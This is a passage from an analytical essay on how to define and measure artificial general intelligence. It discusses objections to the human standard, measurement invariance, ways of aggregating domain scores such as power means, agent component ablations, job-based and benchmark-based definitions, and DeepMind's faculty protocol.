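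They answer most objections by saying that people have the same fault. For example, they compare the things models make up to people's false memories. They accept that models need far more examples than children do, but argue that a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took a year. They also reject the objection that models have no internal model of the world, saying that having one requires only being able to say what would happen if circumstances were different.

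The chess answer is the least convincing. Slow learning can produce an excellent player, but the chess master's intelligence is general partly because she could now take up bridge, and her strength at chess is little evidence of that. The exam system imagined at the start, which beats specialists on written tests but never improves with practice, would do very well on the first two tiers. Breadth and depth measure how much a system can already do, so evaluators could easily overlook an inability to learn.

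Daniel Story, another reader of Daily Nous, pointed out that the article dismisses the demand for a body as biased towards humans, but has the same bias in its own definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. *Turing cycles* (2026) similarly complains that the article slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI", though its bigger objection is to the question itself.

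Another objection, from the philosopher Tim Maudlin, is that behaviour can't define intelligence, because a machine that looks up stored replies, like Ned Block's, could pass any typed test without being intelligent. He thinks behaviour is only evidence, which we should weigh alongside everything else we know. A quick look is enough to identify fruit in a grocer's shop, but not if we know that many people have been making convincing imitations. He's right that a system's history matters. A high mark in a law exam means less if the candidate has read thousands of similar papers. His remedy is to look at how the system came about, but a tester can also change the questions.

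In a short reply in *Nature* and a longer version online, Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that companies train systems on benchmarks or similar material, that the same behaviour can come from quite different processes, and that models lack persistent goals. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs containing people, including photographs they had never seen before, but nobody infers from this that the pigeons could reason flexibly about people.

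They go too far in saying that similar behaviour provides no insight into the underlying processes. Their own best evidence of a difference, the overconfident verdicts on news sources, is behaviour observed in harder cases, where people and models no longer acted alike. Their history is also selective. They treat economic definitions of AGI as a recent attempt to redefine the term, but the earliest known use, by Gubrud in 1997, was about replacing people in industry and war. Their claim that models struggle with long reasoning needs qualifying, because agents can now finish many tasks that take a person hours.

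How far the claim succeeds depends heavily on the definition of AGI. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) checked a similar claim against five families of definition. That claim was that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and it passed only on the definition based on performance. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone and used sources from 2024 and 2025, so the verdict on learning new skills may already be out of date. For that verdict, the paper cites an ARC-AGI score of 24 percent, far below what models have since achieved on the same series of puzzles.

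### Is anyone generally intelligent?

Chen and colleagues assume that people have general intelligence. They set aside the opposing view, that nobody has it, as too remote from most discussion of AI. Alison Gopnik, who holds that view, argues in Scientific American that different problems need different abilities, that no single kind of intelligence can do everything, and that some abilities conflict, such as quick learning and long-term planning in young children. She calls AGI little more than "a very good marketing slogan".

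In a similar mathematical result, David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 that all search methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem of a certain kind, so a method that beats random guessing on some problems must do worse than guessing on others. This rules out an intelligence that is good at everything, but not one that is good at the problems our world contains, which are a tiny and unusually orderly selection of the possible ones.

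Kenny Easwaran, also commenting on Daily Nous, doubts that Turing would have shared the article's assumption. Turing had a precise idea of universal computation, in which one machine can imitate any other, but it isn't clear that he would have applied it to intelligence. Dietrich and colleagues aren't sure that humans have general intelligence either, since generations of people have failed to solve many social and ethical problems.

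These are good objections to treating general intelligence as a single power that works on anything. They are much less serious for a list of capacities, and Gopnik's trade-offs may even favour the weak version of a complete mind. If fast learning interferes with planning, no mind can be as good as possible at both, but a child still does some of each. A similar conflict arises in machines when new training damages old skills. This makes it hard to build a system that learns quickly and forgets nothing, but it is no obstacle to building one that learns slowly and forgets a good deal.

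*if your agi definition excludes most humans it sucks* starts from the opposite assumption, that ordinary people are the best examples of general intelligence and any definition must include them. Its "weak AGI" has human-level reasoning but might lack long-term memory, perception or the ability to keep learning. This differs from a weak but complete mind, which has all the capacities but uses them badly.

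### When the standard is too human

A list based on the human mind may exclude minds that get the same results in other ways. If octopuses were the standard, people would fail because they can't control eight arms independently. Chen and colleagues mention this ability to show that no intelligence has to do everything. Burnell and colleagues reduce the problem by ignoring how a system gets its results.

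A machine may not need a human ability that exists to get round a human limit. Burnell and colleagues describe attention as critical when a system has limited resources and a complex environment. A machine that could process everything in front of it at once might not need to focus on one part. It would fail a test of attention only if it got distracted, and if it never did, the tester couldn't tell whether it had excellent attention or none. The sensible rule for judging completeness is to give a system credit whenever it does the job that a capacity does for people.

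### The same test in a person and a machine

The same test may measure different things in people and machines. Vocabulary is a fairly good guide to reasoning in people, partly because they have to work out many words from context after seeing them only a few times. The same words may appear many thousands of times in a language model's training text, so its vocabulary mostly reflects that text. Mitchell argues that a machine with a given score on an exam such as the bar can't necessarily do what a person with that score could do.

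Psychologists call the condition that has to hold measurement invariance. For a test to measure the same ability in two groups, it must be true that

P(score | ability, group) = P(score | ability)

Once we know someone's level of ability, learning which group they belong to shouldn't change the chance of any particular score. In the factor model behind CHC theory, this requires, among other things, that each test depend on its factor as strongly in machines as in people. Nothing guarantees that, because the factors come only from comparing people with one another.

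In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) tried the comparison with machines instead, treating 39 language models as the test-takers and 14 benchmarks as the tests. Among the eight benchmarks with enough shared results, all 28 correlations between pairs were positive, averaging 0.82. He then looked for the weighted combination of scores that varied most between models. Among 19 models that had all taken the same five benchmarks, this combination accounted for 90 percent of the variation in scores, compared with 40 to 60 percent in typical human tests.

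It would be easy to conclude that models have more general intelligence than people. But Krakauer warns that the models aren't like a sample of people, because companies designed each one to improve on earlier ones, trained them on overlapping text and aimed at known benchmarks. A little arithmetic shows how much the first of these can do. Suppose half the models are old and average 40 on two tests, and half are new and average 80. Within each generation, the two scores are unrelated and have a standard deviation of 10. Then

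correlation = variance between generations / total variance = 20² / (20² + 10²) = 0.8

Two abilities with no connection at all would look closely related, simply because newer models are better at both.

The next combination put GSM8K, a set of school word problems, on one side with a programming test, and MATH, a set of competition problems, on the other with a test of advanced science. A list based on human abilities would put both sets of mathematics problems in one domain. This combination explained only about 7 percent of the variation among 19 models, so it's weak evidence for any particular division, but it illustrates how a machine's abilities could divide differently from those on a human-based list.

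Krakauer also found that the main combination explained 92 percent of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64 percent among those from September 2024 onwards, when companies began training models to reason at length. The later group had only four models, which he says is too few to confirm a second factor. He cites an earlier study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac, which found a general factor that explained about 66 percent of the variation. They preferred the term "achievement" to "intelligence" because what the models had resembled accumulated knowledge more than the ability to solve new problems.

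A tester shouldn't use one score to represent a whole human domain. A person who recalled every detail of a week's instructions would probably act on most of them. Models can recall nearly everything when asked and still fail to follow the instructions without a reminder, so recalling instructions and acting on them need separate tests. More generally, if scores on two tests are correlated in people, testers have to check that they are also correlated in machines before using one to predict the other.

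### Why keep the human standard?

People are the only example of general intelligence that nearly everyone, including Chen and colleagues, accepts. Without the human mind as a standard, a designer could list whatever capacities a favoured system already had and call the list complete.

The human standard is also useful because people designed most jobs, tools and institutions for other people. The invoice office never wrote down that a clerk must remember the previous day, because every clerk it hired could. A list of human abilities can therefore reveal demands that a job description leaves out. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that can't plan to struggle with long tasks, and one with poor social understanding to struggle in complicated dealings with people. They admit that researchers still have to demonstrate these links. The prediction also covers only human tasks, and a system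 that failed all of them might be very good at something no person had thought of doing.

Some requirements help a system deal with a wide range of unfamiliar problems, which is what "general" means here, while others only make it more like a person. The verdicts below are matters of judgement.

| Requirement | Needed to be general? | Needed to be human-like? |
|---|---|---|
| Learning something unfamiliar | Yes | Yes |
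| Analogy and extended reasoning | Yes | Yes |
| Working out subgoals | Yes | Yes |
| Noticing some of its own mistakes | Yes | Yes |
| Remembering events a week later | Probably not, as people with amnesia show | Yes |
| Holding a conversation | No, as people with severe aphasia suggest | Yes |
| Starting things unprompted | No | Yes |
| Sight, hearing or any other particular sense | No | No |
| A body that moves | No | No, though people normally have one |

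Being human-like may be a useful standard without being a good goal. Dietrich and colleagues argue that a machine with a human-like psychology could suffer, and that building one out of curiosity or to get cheap labour would be wrong. They would prefer AIs that make up for human weaknesses. Even so, they want an AI to know when it can't solve a problem alone, and to understand other minds well enough to ask the right one for help. That would take self-monitoring and some social understanding.

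## Can strength in one capacity make up for the lack of another?

A tester who has scored a system on every capacity still has to decide how to combine the scores. If the tester adds them, a system with full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories gets the same total as a system with half marks in both.

Hendrycks and colleagues, who published their scores in 2025, add them across ten domains. Each domain is worth up to 10 percent, and a total of 100 percent counts as AGI.

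| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Because the domains have equal weights, the total is also the average of the ten domain scores when each is out of 100.

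The 30-point rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5 came from seven domains, with no change in storage, retrieval or speed. A later model could reach 90 percent without being able to store anything. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total could be misleading in exactly that case, and recommend reporting the whole profile. They also compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power, which is hard to reconcile with a total in which strong parts make up for weak ones.

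Averaging doesn't make it easier to qualify as an AGI, though, because a total of 100 requires full marks in everything. Aguilera Briones also reads the definition as requiring a system to match an adult across the whole profile. Averaging matters when someone takes GPT-5's score of 57 percent to mean that it is more than halfway to AGI.

*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) separates two assumptions behind that reading. The first is that the scores share a scale, so that five points in law are as much of an improvement as five points in arithmetic. The second is that a gain in one domain may offset a failure in another. Offsetting can be acceptable in a rough index, but skill at arithmetic doesn't make up for a legal assistant citing a nonexistent case.

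### Means that give weak scores more influence

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that a general intelligence needs adequate ability in every essential domain. In place of the ordinary average, the paper uses the power mean:

power mean = ((*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

where *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the domain scores, *n* is the number of domains, and *p* is an exponent that the evaluator chooses. To calculate it, raise each score to the power *p*, average the results, and then undo the power.

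When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. The formula doesn't work when *p* is 0, so the geometric mean (the *n*th root of the product of all *n* scores) replaces it. When *p* is −1, the result is the harmonic mean. As *p* falls further, the result approaches the lowest score.

A system that scores 90 in one domain and 10 in another has an average of 50, but its power mean is 40 at *p* = 0.5, 30 at *p* = 0, and 18 at *p* = −1. A system that scores 50 in both domains gets 50 at every exponent. The weak score gains influence because a lower exponent shrinks large scores more than small ones. At *p* = −1, the formula averages 1/90 and 1/10, so the weak domain contributes nine times as much as the strong one.

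Fourati calculates the power mean for every exponent from −1 to 1 and averages the results to get an overall score.

| Exponent | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | 27 | 58 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 50 |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 0 | 16 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 0 | 0 |
| Overall score, from the whole curve | 7 | 24 |

GPT-5's average here is one point above the total of 57 in the domain table. Its geometric mean is 16, even though multiplying by a storage score of zero should give zero. This is because Fourati replaces every zero with a floor of one millionth, which also avoids dividing by zero when the exponent is negative. The 16 fits a floor of one millionth of full marks, but the printed formula implies one millionth of a point on the 100-point scale, which would give about 10. The choice between these floors changes the result by about 6 points, though both are far too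 small for any test to detect.

A system's lowest score matters less once none of its scores is zero. Fourati calculates that raising GPT-5's storage score from 0 to 30 would add only 3 points to its average but more than double its overall score. On a separate set of 17 benchmarks, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a lowest score of 23, an average of 72 and an overall score of 67.

Fourati supports the overall score by pointing out that GPT-5's 24 is close to the roughly 10 to 18 percent that versions of the model got on ARC-AGI-2. This is probably a coincidence. A system with full marks in nine domains and zero for storage would have an overall score of about 38, however good it was at puzzles. Later models have scored far higher on ARC-AGI-2, but a model with fixed weights would still get zero for storage.

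### A lopsided system and an even one

The table compares GPT-5 with an imaginary system that scores 30 out of 100 in all ten domains. GPT-5's published scores are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. The table also includes two altered versions of GPT-5, in which the storage score is 1 or 10 instead of 0.

| System | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum | Domains above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
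| GPT-5 | 57 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| GPT-5 with storage at 1 | 57 | 39 | 1 | 10 |
| GPT-5 with storage at 10 | 58 | 49 | 10 | 10 |
| Even system | 30 | 30 | 30 | 10 |

GPT-5 has a much higher average than the even system, but the even system scores higher on every other measure. The geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of all ten scores, and GPT-5's nine scores other than storage multiply to about 7.3 × 10¹⁵. A storage score of 0 makes the product, and therefore the geometric mean, zero. A storage score of 1 gives a geometric mean of about 39, and a score of 10 raises it only to about 49.

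Raising the storage score from 0 to 1 therefore adds 39 points to the geometric mean, while raising it from 1 to 10 adds only 10 more. GPT-5 would overtake the even system once its storage score passed about 0.08 out of 100. No tester could reliably tell 0.08 from zero, so the geometric mean is a poor way to choose between these two systems.

A rule that gives zero to any system lacking a capacity also treats all incomplete systems alike. A person who cannot remember any new events but has full marks everywhere else, a brilliant person deaf from birth, and an object with no mental capacities would all score zero, whereas the average at least separates them.

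The minimum changes more smoothly. With storage at 10, GPT-5 is still behind the even system, and perfect storage would only bring it level, because its speed score is also 30. But the minimum depends on how finely the domains are divided. Fourati recalculated GPT-5's auditory score as a geometric mean of its parts, and it fell from 60 to nearly zero because GPT-5 had failed the tests of rhythm, musical judgement and speech sounds. An evaluator who took the minimum of those parts would give a system no credit for hearing even if it had failed only the rhythm test.

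### What a zero means

A zero on these tests doesn't always mean an ability is missing, because many of the pass marks are close to a capable adult's level. For induction, Hendrycks and colleagues use Raven's matrices, in which the solver works out the missing piece of a pattern. A system that scores below the human median gets zero, as would about half of all people. Deduction requires 86 percent on a test of logic, so a system with 85 percent would also get zero. GPT-5 got zero for avoiding made-up facts because it made up at least 5 percent of its answers, which doesn't mean everything it recalled was false.

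GPT-4's zero for on-the-spot reasoning means that it missed the pass marks in all five parts of the domain. It could still do some reasoning, as its results on Lewis and Mitchell's letter puzzles show. Its zero for visual processing does reflect a missing ability, because the version tested couldn't take in or produce images. The zeros for storage also reflect missing abilities, at least for a model on its own.

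Pass marks also change what the even system's scores mean. A score of 30 suggests that it meets the adult standard on about a third of the marks in a domain, and it might fail the rest completely. The weak all-round system imagined at the start, which does everything a little worse than an average adult, might instead miss nearly every pass mark and score close to zero in total. A typical seven-year-old would also lose most of the marks.

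The tests could still help readers judge completeness if testers published the raw results. A reader who saw a score of 85 percent on logic would know that the system could reason, even though it narrowly failed the test.

### Where does a capacity begin?

Any score above zero is too low a threshold for saying a capacity is present, because guessing earns about 25 percent on a multiple-choice test with four options. A tester has to compare the system with chance, or with a copy that lacks the capacity, such as the same system with its memory store wiped. Even then, a tester with a large enough test could find that a system remembers 1 percent of what it hears, which would be real memory but almost useless.

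A better threshold is the level at which a capacity becomes useful, which depends on the job. A waiter who remembers the names of three in ten regular customers may please them, but it would be dangerous to remember only three in ten of their allergies. The level also depends on what else the system can do, since someone who writes everything down needs to remember less.

Another option is to set the threshold at the level of some healthy adult, such as the lowest scorer in a representative sample, because we already accept that these people have general intelligence. But a larger sample will usually include someone with a lower score, so the threshold would fall as the tester recruited more people. This threshold might also exclude children.

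Requiring the level of a typical adult would be much too strict. One of Burnell and colleagues' example profiles shows a system that scores above the human median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in 1,024 would do so (0.5¹⁰). They are related, so more people would pass, but at least half would fail however strong the link.

A tester could also give partial credit for a weak ability. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) scores each domain 0, 0.5 or 1, but it then averages the cognitive domains and gives sensing and movement half of the total weight. A system with full marks for thinking and nothing for sensing or moving therefore gets 0.5 overall, the same as a system that scores 0.5 in everything.

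For a weak but complete mind, the best threshold for each capacity is probably modest usefulness. The system should do clearly better on new material than it would without the capacity, and well enough for the everyday purposes of a seven-year-old. The exact line will be somewhat arbitrary, but the system has to cross it separately for every capacity on the list, so strength in mathematics can't make up for a lack of memory.

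### When one part does another's work

In practice, one part of a system can sometimes substitute for another. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that people use a large context window in place of long-term memory, but they think this fails for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated information. Results from MemoryArena, a test whose tasks extend over several linked sessions, give some support to the view that a long context is a partial but poor substitute. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents with an active memory completed over 80 percent of the tasks, while those with only a long context completed roughly 45 percent.

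One part substitutes better for another when both hold similar information. *RecMem* (2026) describes a memory system with three stores: one for raw conversations, one for summaries of events and one for separate facts. The researchers removed one store at a time.

| Memory system | Score |
|---|---|
| All three stores | 81.1 |
| Without summaries of events | 79.9 |
| Without separate facts | 70.6 |
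| Without raw conversations | 51.9 |

Losing the summaries made little difference because the facts included details that the summaries had left out. A tester who looked only at the final score might conclude that the system did not need a record of events. This is a good reason to test each capacity directly as well as by removing it.

### Are the parts enough?

Herd argues in *Real AGI* that the capacities strengthen one another. A system that can learn will keep the results of slow reasoning and can use the strategies it has learned to reason more efficiently. A clerk who took an afternoon to find an invoice entered with the wrong sign can look for that mistake first next time. A system that reasoned as well but couldn't learn would need the whole afternoon again. If Herd is right, a weak mind with every capacity could be more useful than you would expect from its separate scores.

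Several commenters on Herd's post thought joining the parts would be the hard step. One expected it to be much harder than building a language model. Another argued that engineers can't write the connections by hand, so the system will have to learn them, and that a single system trained as a whole might succeed first. A more optimistic commenter mentioned "Integration Hell", engineers' term for the trouble of getting many components to work together, but thought engineers could predictably solve it.

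Herd had worked on two large projects to connect the parts of cognitive architectures, and he agreed that the work was a nightmare. But he expected it to be easier with a language model in charge.

The commenters are right that having the parts isn't enough. *M-Plan* (2026) gave an agent both a short-term and a long-term memory, then stopped the long-term memory from passing past cases to the short-term one. The agent still had both memories but solved substantially fewer planning problems.

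Some evidence also supports Herd's view that capacities help one another. In *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), an agent that could look up its past successes completed 95 percent of tasks without the other planning components and 97 percent with them. But the agent had relied on those components to collect good experience in the first place, so the small difference understates their contribution.

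### Adding one component at a time

Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested five agent components more systematically: planning, tools, memory, step-by-step reasoning and reflection. Liu tried all 32 combinations, from an agent with none of the components to one with all five, using a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B.

On questions that require facts from several documents, the agent with tools alone scored 0.233 out of 1, averaged over ten runs. With all five components it scored 0.177. On school word problems, one component wasn't enough:

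| Components | Word problems solved |
|---|---|
| Tools | 22% |
| Tools and reflection | 33% |
| Tools, reasoning and reflection | 43% |
| Tools, reasoning, reflection and memory | 42% |
| All five | 24% |

Reasoning and reflection clearly helped, as Herd would expect. But adding planning to the other four wiped out nearly all of the gain, which is closer to what the sceptics expected.

Adding components may do less harm when the model controlling them is stronger, but it doesn't always help. In single runs on the document questions, adding reflection to tools lowered the small model's score from 0.284 to 0.212 but raised a larger Llama model's score from 0.369 to 0.441. The combinations Liu tried made almost no difference for Claude Haiku 4.5. These results give Herd's reply a little support, though only the small model was tested in repeated runs.

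The result can also depend on the software around the model. *Benchmarking LLM-based agents for single-cell omics analysis* (2025) found that planning ahead improved results in one agent framework and made them worse in another, though both used the same language model.

These results come from testing particular pieces of software on short tasks, so they don't show that a capacity such as planning makes a mind worse. Liu's planning component was an instruction to break the task into smaller goals, and the model could already plan to some extent without it. The memory component kept notes only during a single question, so it could not help the model recall anything from a week earlier. A person might also do worse on a sum when given five sets of instructions for it.

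A better test would compare how well a system performs on each ability separately with how well it performs on tasks that require them together. Suppose it remembers a useful lesson from last month 80 percent of the time and, when reminded of the lesson, applies it correctly 70 percent of the time. If the failures are independent and combining the abilities makes neither less reliable, it should succeed without a reminder about 56 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.7). If it succeeds only 20 percent of the time, it has both abilities but combines them poorly.

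## How do definitions based on benchmark scores differ?

Many definitions of AGI are based on how well a system performs tasks compared with people, rather than on separate tests of abilities such as memory and reasoning. Employers usually judge clerks the same way, by whether they can do the work.

### Levels of AGI

The best-known example is *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Meredith Ringel Morris, Shane Legg and colleagues at Google DeepMind. The paper grades performance by the share of skilled adults a system beats, and separately records whether the system is narrow or general.

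| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
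| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

Morris and colleagues use "skilled" to mean having the skill in question, so they would compare a program that corrects English only with adults who are fluent and literate in English. To count as Competent AGI, a system has to reach the 50th percentile of these skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, so it could still do very badly on some of them. Aguilera Briones notes that Competent AGI is the level closest to what most people had previously meant by AGI.

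In defining their levels, Morris and colleagues expected a general system to learn new skills as well as use what it already knows. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) repeats this requirement when it adopts their table. But Morris and colleagues didn't supply a set of tasks, and the result depends heavily on which ones a tester picks. Aguilera Briones points out that a phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or how much help or effort each side may use.

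### Economic value and jobs

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Like Gubrud's 1997 definition, this is about replacing workers. Abilities used in unpaid activities, such as talking to a friend, count only if some paid job also needs them.

A definition based on work also needs a way to measure that work, and the choice makes a large difference. In autumn 2025, OpenAI released GDPval, which covers tasks from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals compared models' work with human work without knowing which was which, and rated the best model's work as good as or better than the human's just under half the time. Weeks later, the Remote Labor Index tested agents on 240 freelance projects, and the best agent completed 2.5 percent of them to an acceptable standard. GDPval's tasks came with the necessary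 files and instructions, while the freelance projects were longer and often involved video or 3D design. Newer systems have almost certainly improved on both scores, but the choice of test would still matter.

A definition can also use profit as its measure. In December 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to define AGI as systems that can generate about $100 billion in profit. A company could in principle earn that much from one very popular narrow product. Aguilera Briones argues that anyone judging a definition should also ask who wrote it, who gains from a particular verdict, and who may revise it. An interest in the outcome is a good reason to have someone other than the company certify whether a system meets the company's definition, though it doesn't make the definition wrong.

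In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng (2026) proposed the "Turing-AGI Test", a job-based test that doesn't depend on revenue. The candidate is either an AI or a skilled person, and a judge designs several days of work for them to do on a computer with internet access and ordinary software. For example, the candidate might train as a call-centre operator and then take calls, with feedback along the way. An AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

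Ng objects to fixed test sets because developers tune their models to them, at least indirectly, and because each set covers only a small part of intelligence. In his test, the judge can choose any work and doesn't reveal it in advance. He also drops the requirement to pass for human, since contestants in the Loebner Prize, a long-running Turing test competition, had fooled judges partly by imitating typing errors.

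Ng's test comes closer to a list of capacities than the other definitions do. The exam system imagined at the start, which begins every morning from the same state, would have no memory of its training on the second day. But a few jobs can't test every capacity. A system able to do 19 jobs in every 20 would have a 60 percent chance of passing all ten randomly chosen trials (0.95¹⁰ = 0.60), so it could pass without using a capacity that only a few jobs require.

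### What scores are good for

Good performance tests have public criteria, so people who disagree about what intelligence is can still agree on whether a system passed. They also allow comparisons over time, as when METR's time horizon measure rose from minutes to hours. They don't require anyone to look inside the system, which is useful because companies often don't allow that and researchers might not recognise a memory or a plan inside one.

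Many people also need scores on realistic work. An employer deciding whether to use an AI for invoices wants to know how many it gets wrong. A system could have a complete mind and still make too many mistakes to be useful. Burnell and colleagues, whose own framework is about faculties, say that testing faculties is no substitute for testing a system on the work it will do.

### Passing by another route

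In 1958, Allen Newell and two colleagues wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. This was reasonable at the time, since the only good chess players were people, who could do many other things. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining up to 200 million positions a second, but it couldn't play draughts.

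Deep Blue was excellent at chess, and its playing differently from Kasparov doesn't count against it. But people were wrong to infer the rest of a mind from its chess. A system can pass a test without the capacity that people would use to pass it, and its score is then weak evidence of how well it would do on other tasks that need that capacity.

The same problem affects tests designed to avoid it. The ARC-AGI-2 puzzles are meant to need no special knowledge, and people can solve them without training. But *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on that year's competition, argues that leading models can still reason only in areas their knowledge covers. Models receive the puzzles as grids of numbers, each standing for a colour. ARC Prize noticed that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think matched the numbers to the correct colours in its reasoning, although the prompt hadn't mentioned ARC or colours. The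 model had evidently learned about this kind of puzzle in training.

That doesn't mean it had seen the answers. A person who has done hundreds of crosswords still has to solve today's, but her time would be poor evidence of how quickly she could learn a completely different kind of puzzle. A model's score on ARC-AGI-2 has the same limitation.

### An exhausted benchmark

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from the institute Epoch AI. When Epoch introduced it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of them. In September 2026, the technology site QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent and then solved the last problem that no AI had managed. Epoch declared the tier saturated, which means its scores no longer show which of the best systems is better.

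The first score was on 50 problems and the second was on a corrected set of 43, but the corrections can't plausibly account for more than a small part of the rise. Very few people could solve even one of these problems.

A model could get full marks on a benchmark whose problems are independent without having any lasting memory. The tester could erase everything the model learned from one problem before giving it the next, and its score would be the same. So no score on such a benchmark, however hard the problems, is evidence that the model remembers anything from one session to another.

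DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has described both kinds of gap. According to Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026), he said in February that models that can win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad could still get elementary questions wrong. He also said that models are "kind of frozen and put out into the world", and that they need to learn from experience after release. More training of the usual kind might make models more reliable, but the inability to learn after release is closer to a missing capacity.

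In November 2026, Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, a benchmark aimed at elementary mistakes (Kelly, 2026, *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*). The name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, an earlier test of expert knowledge. The new exam has 544 simple questions in text and images, grouped into 136 families of four similar questions. One question asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

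In *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, Rojas (2026) reports results for 18 models. The best five got 96 to 98 percent of questions right on a single attempt, and they could solve every family of questions when given four attempts. But when a model had to get all four questions in a family right every time, the same five averaged 85.6 percent.

Most of that drop comes from requiring all four answers in a family to be right. A model that gets 97 percent of questions right, with its mistakes scattered at random, will get all four right 89 percent of the time (0.97⁴ = 0.89). People make careless mistakes too. If they failed 0.5 to 1 percent of these questions, the rate METR mentions for trivial tasks, they would get all four right in 96 to 98 percent of families. The best models are therefore probably less reliable than a careful person, but they can do this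 sort of task.

Rojas adds that errors in visual perception caused 73 percent of the wrong answers, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. The exam is therefore useful for revealing a weak capacity alongside some very strong ones. But like FrontierMath, it consists of separate questions, so it can't detect that a long-term memory is missing.

### Who would pass?

By the standards of *Levels of AGI*, most people might not be competent general intelligences. The paper compares performance on each task with that of adults who have the relevant skill, so a bus driver would be compared with programmers at programming, translators at translation and accountants at accounting. If the list of tasks were long and varied, she might score below the 50th percentile on most of them, which would put her at the Emerging level with the ChatGPT of 2023. Morris and colleagues designed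 the scale for machines, and she would do better on a list of everyday tasks, but this is still a strange result for a scale of general intelligence.

Hassabis's standard is higher still. He said in February that AGI would coincide with "true creativity", including the ability to come up with the right questions and hypotheses in science. He said this ability separates great scientists from good ones, so good scientists might not meet his standard.

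The essay *if your agi definition excludes most humans it sucks* argues that defining AGI by "anything a human can do on a computer" is ambiguous, because the phrase sounds like an ordinary person's ability but includes whatever Einstein could have done on one. As a result, people present AGI as the point at which machines reach human level, but say it is far away because current models can't do things that almost no human can do. The essay suggests "strong AGI" for a system that can do everything the average person can do on a computer, and "baby AGI" for one that solves new problems at a level well within the human range, even if below average. It claims that baby AGI already exists.

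One commenter took the opposite view, that a definition is bad if it includes most humans. The commenter argued that the interesting things humanity does depend on abilities most people lack, and that people who have spent years reading about the dangers of AGI will expect the word to mean something that powerful. This is a fair point about how people will understand the term, and a good reason to have a separate name for very powerful systems, as the essay's author replied. But it doesn't justify denying that ordinary people have general intelligence.

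Another commenter proposed comparing AI with the median human after a month of training in the task, which I think is a better standard than either. Most people in the world don't know the rules of chess, but they could learn to play passably in a month. This standard counts what people could learn as well as what they already know, and an AI could reasonably be given the same month. The bus driver would do much better by this measure. A system would do much worse if it couldn't retain what it learned.

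### DeepMind's protocol

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a 2026 paper by Burnell and colleagues, combines a definition based on faculties with one based on scores. It lists ten faculties and measures an AI system's performance on each against people's.

The protocol addresses several objections to ordinary benchmarks. Testers keep the tests private so that developers can't train on them, and an independent party checks both the tests and the results. Each test targets one faculty, and each faculty gets several tests in different formats so that a quirk of one format doesn't determine the score. Some tasks should be easy for people. The human sample consists of ordinary educated adults.

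The protocol also gives a separate result for each faculty instead of a single total, so if a system reasoned brilliantly but could not learn, its results would clearly show this.

A missing ability is harder to notice when it is only one part of a faculty. DeepMind divides memory into five parts, one of which is prospective memory, or remembering to do things later. Suppose people typically score 60 out of 100 on each part, and a system scores 80 on the other four and zero on prospective memory. If the tester averages the marks, the system gets 64 for memory, which is above the typical person's 60, even though it never remembers to do what it planned.

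Burnell and colleagues suggest a more sophisticated way to score each faculty, called item response theory, which takes account of how hard each question is. In its simplest form

chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*d* − *a*))

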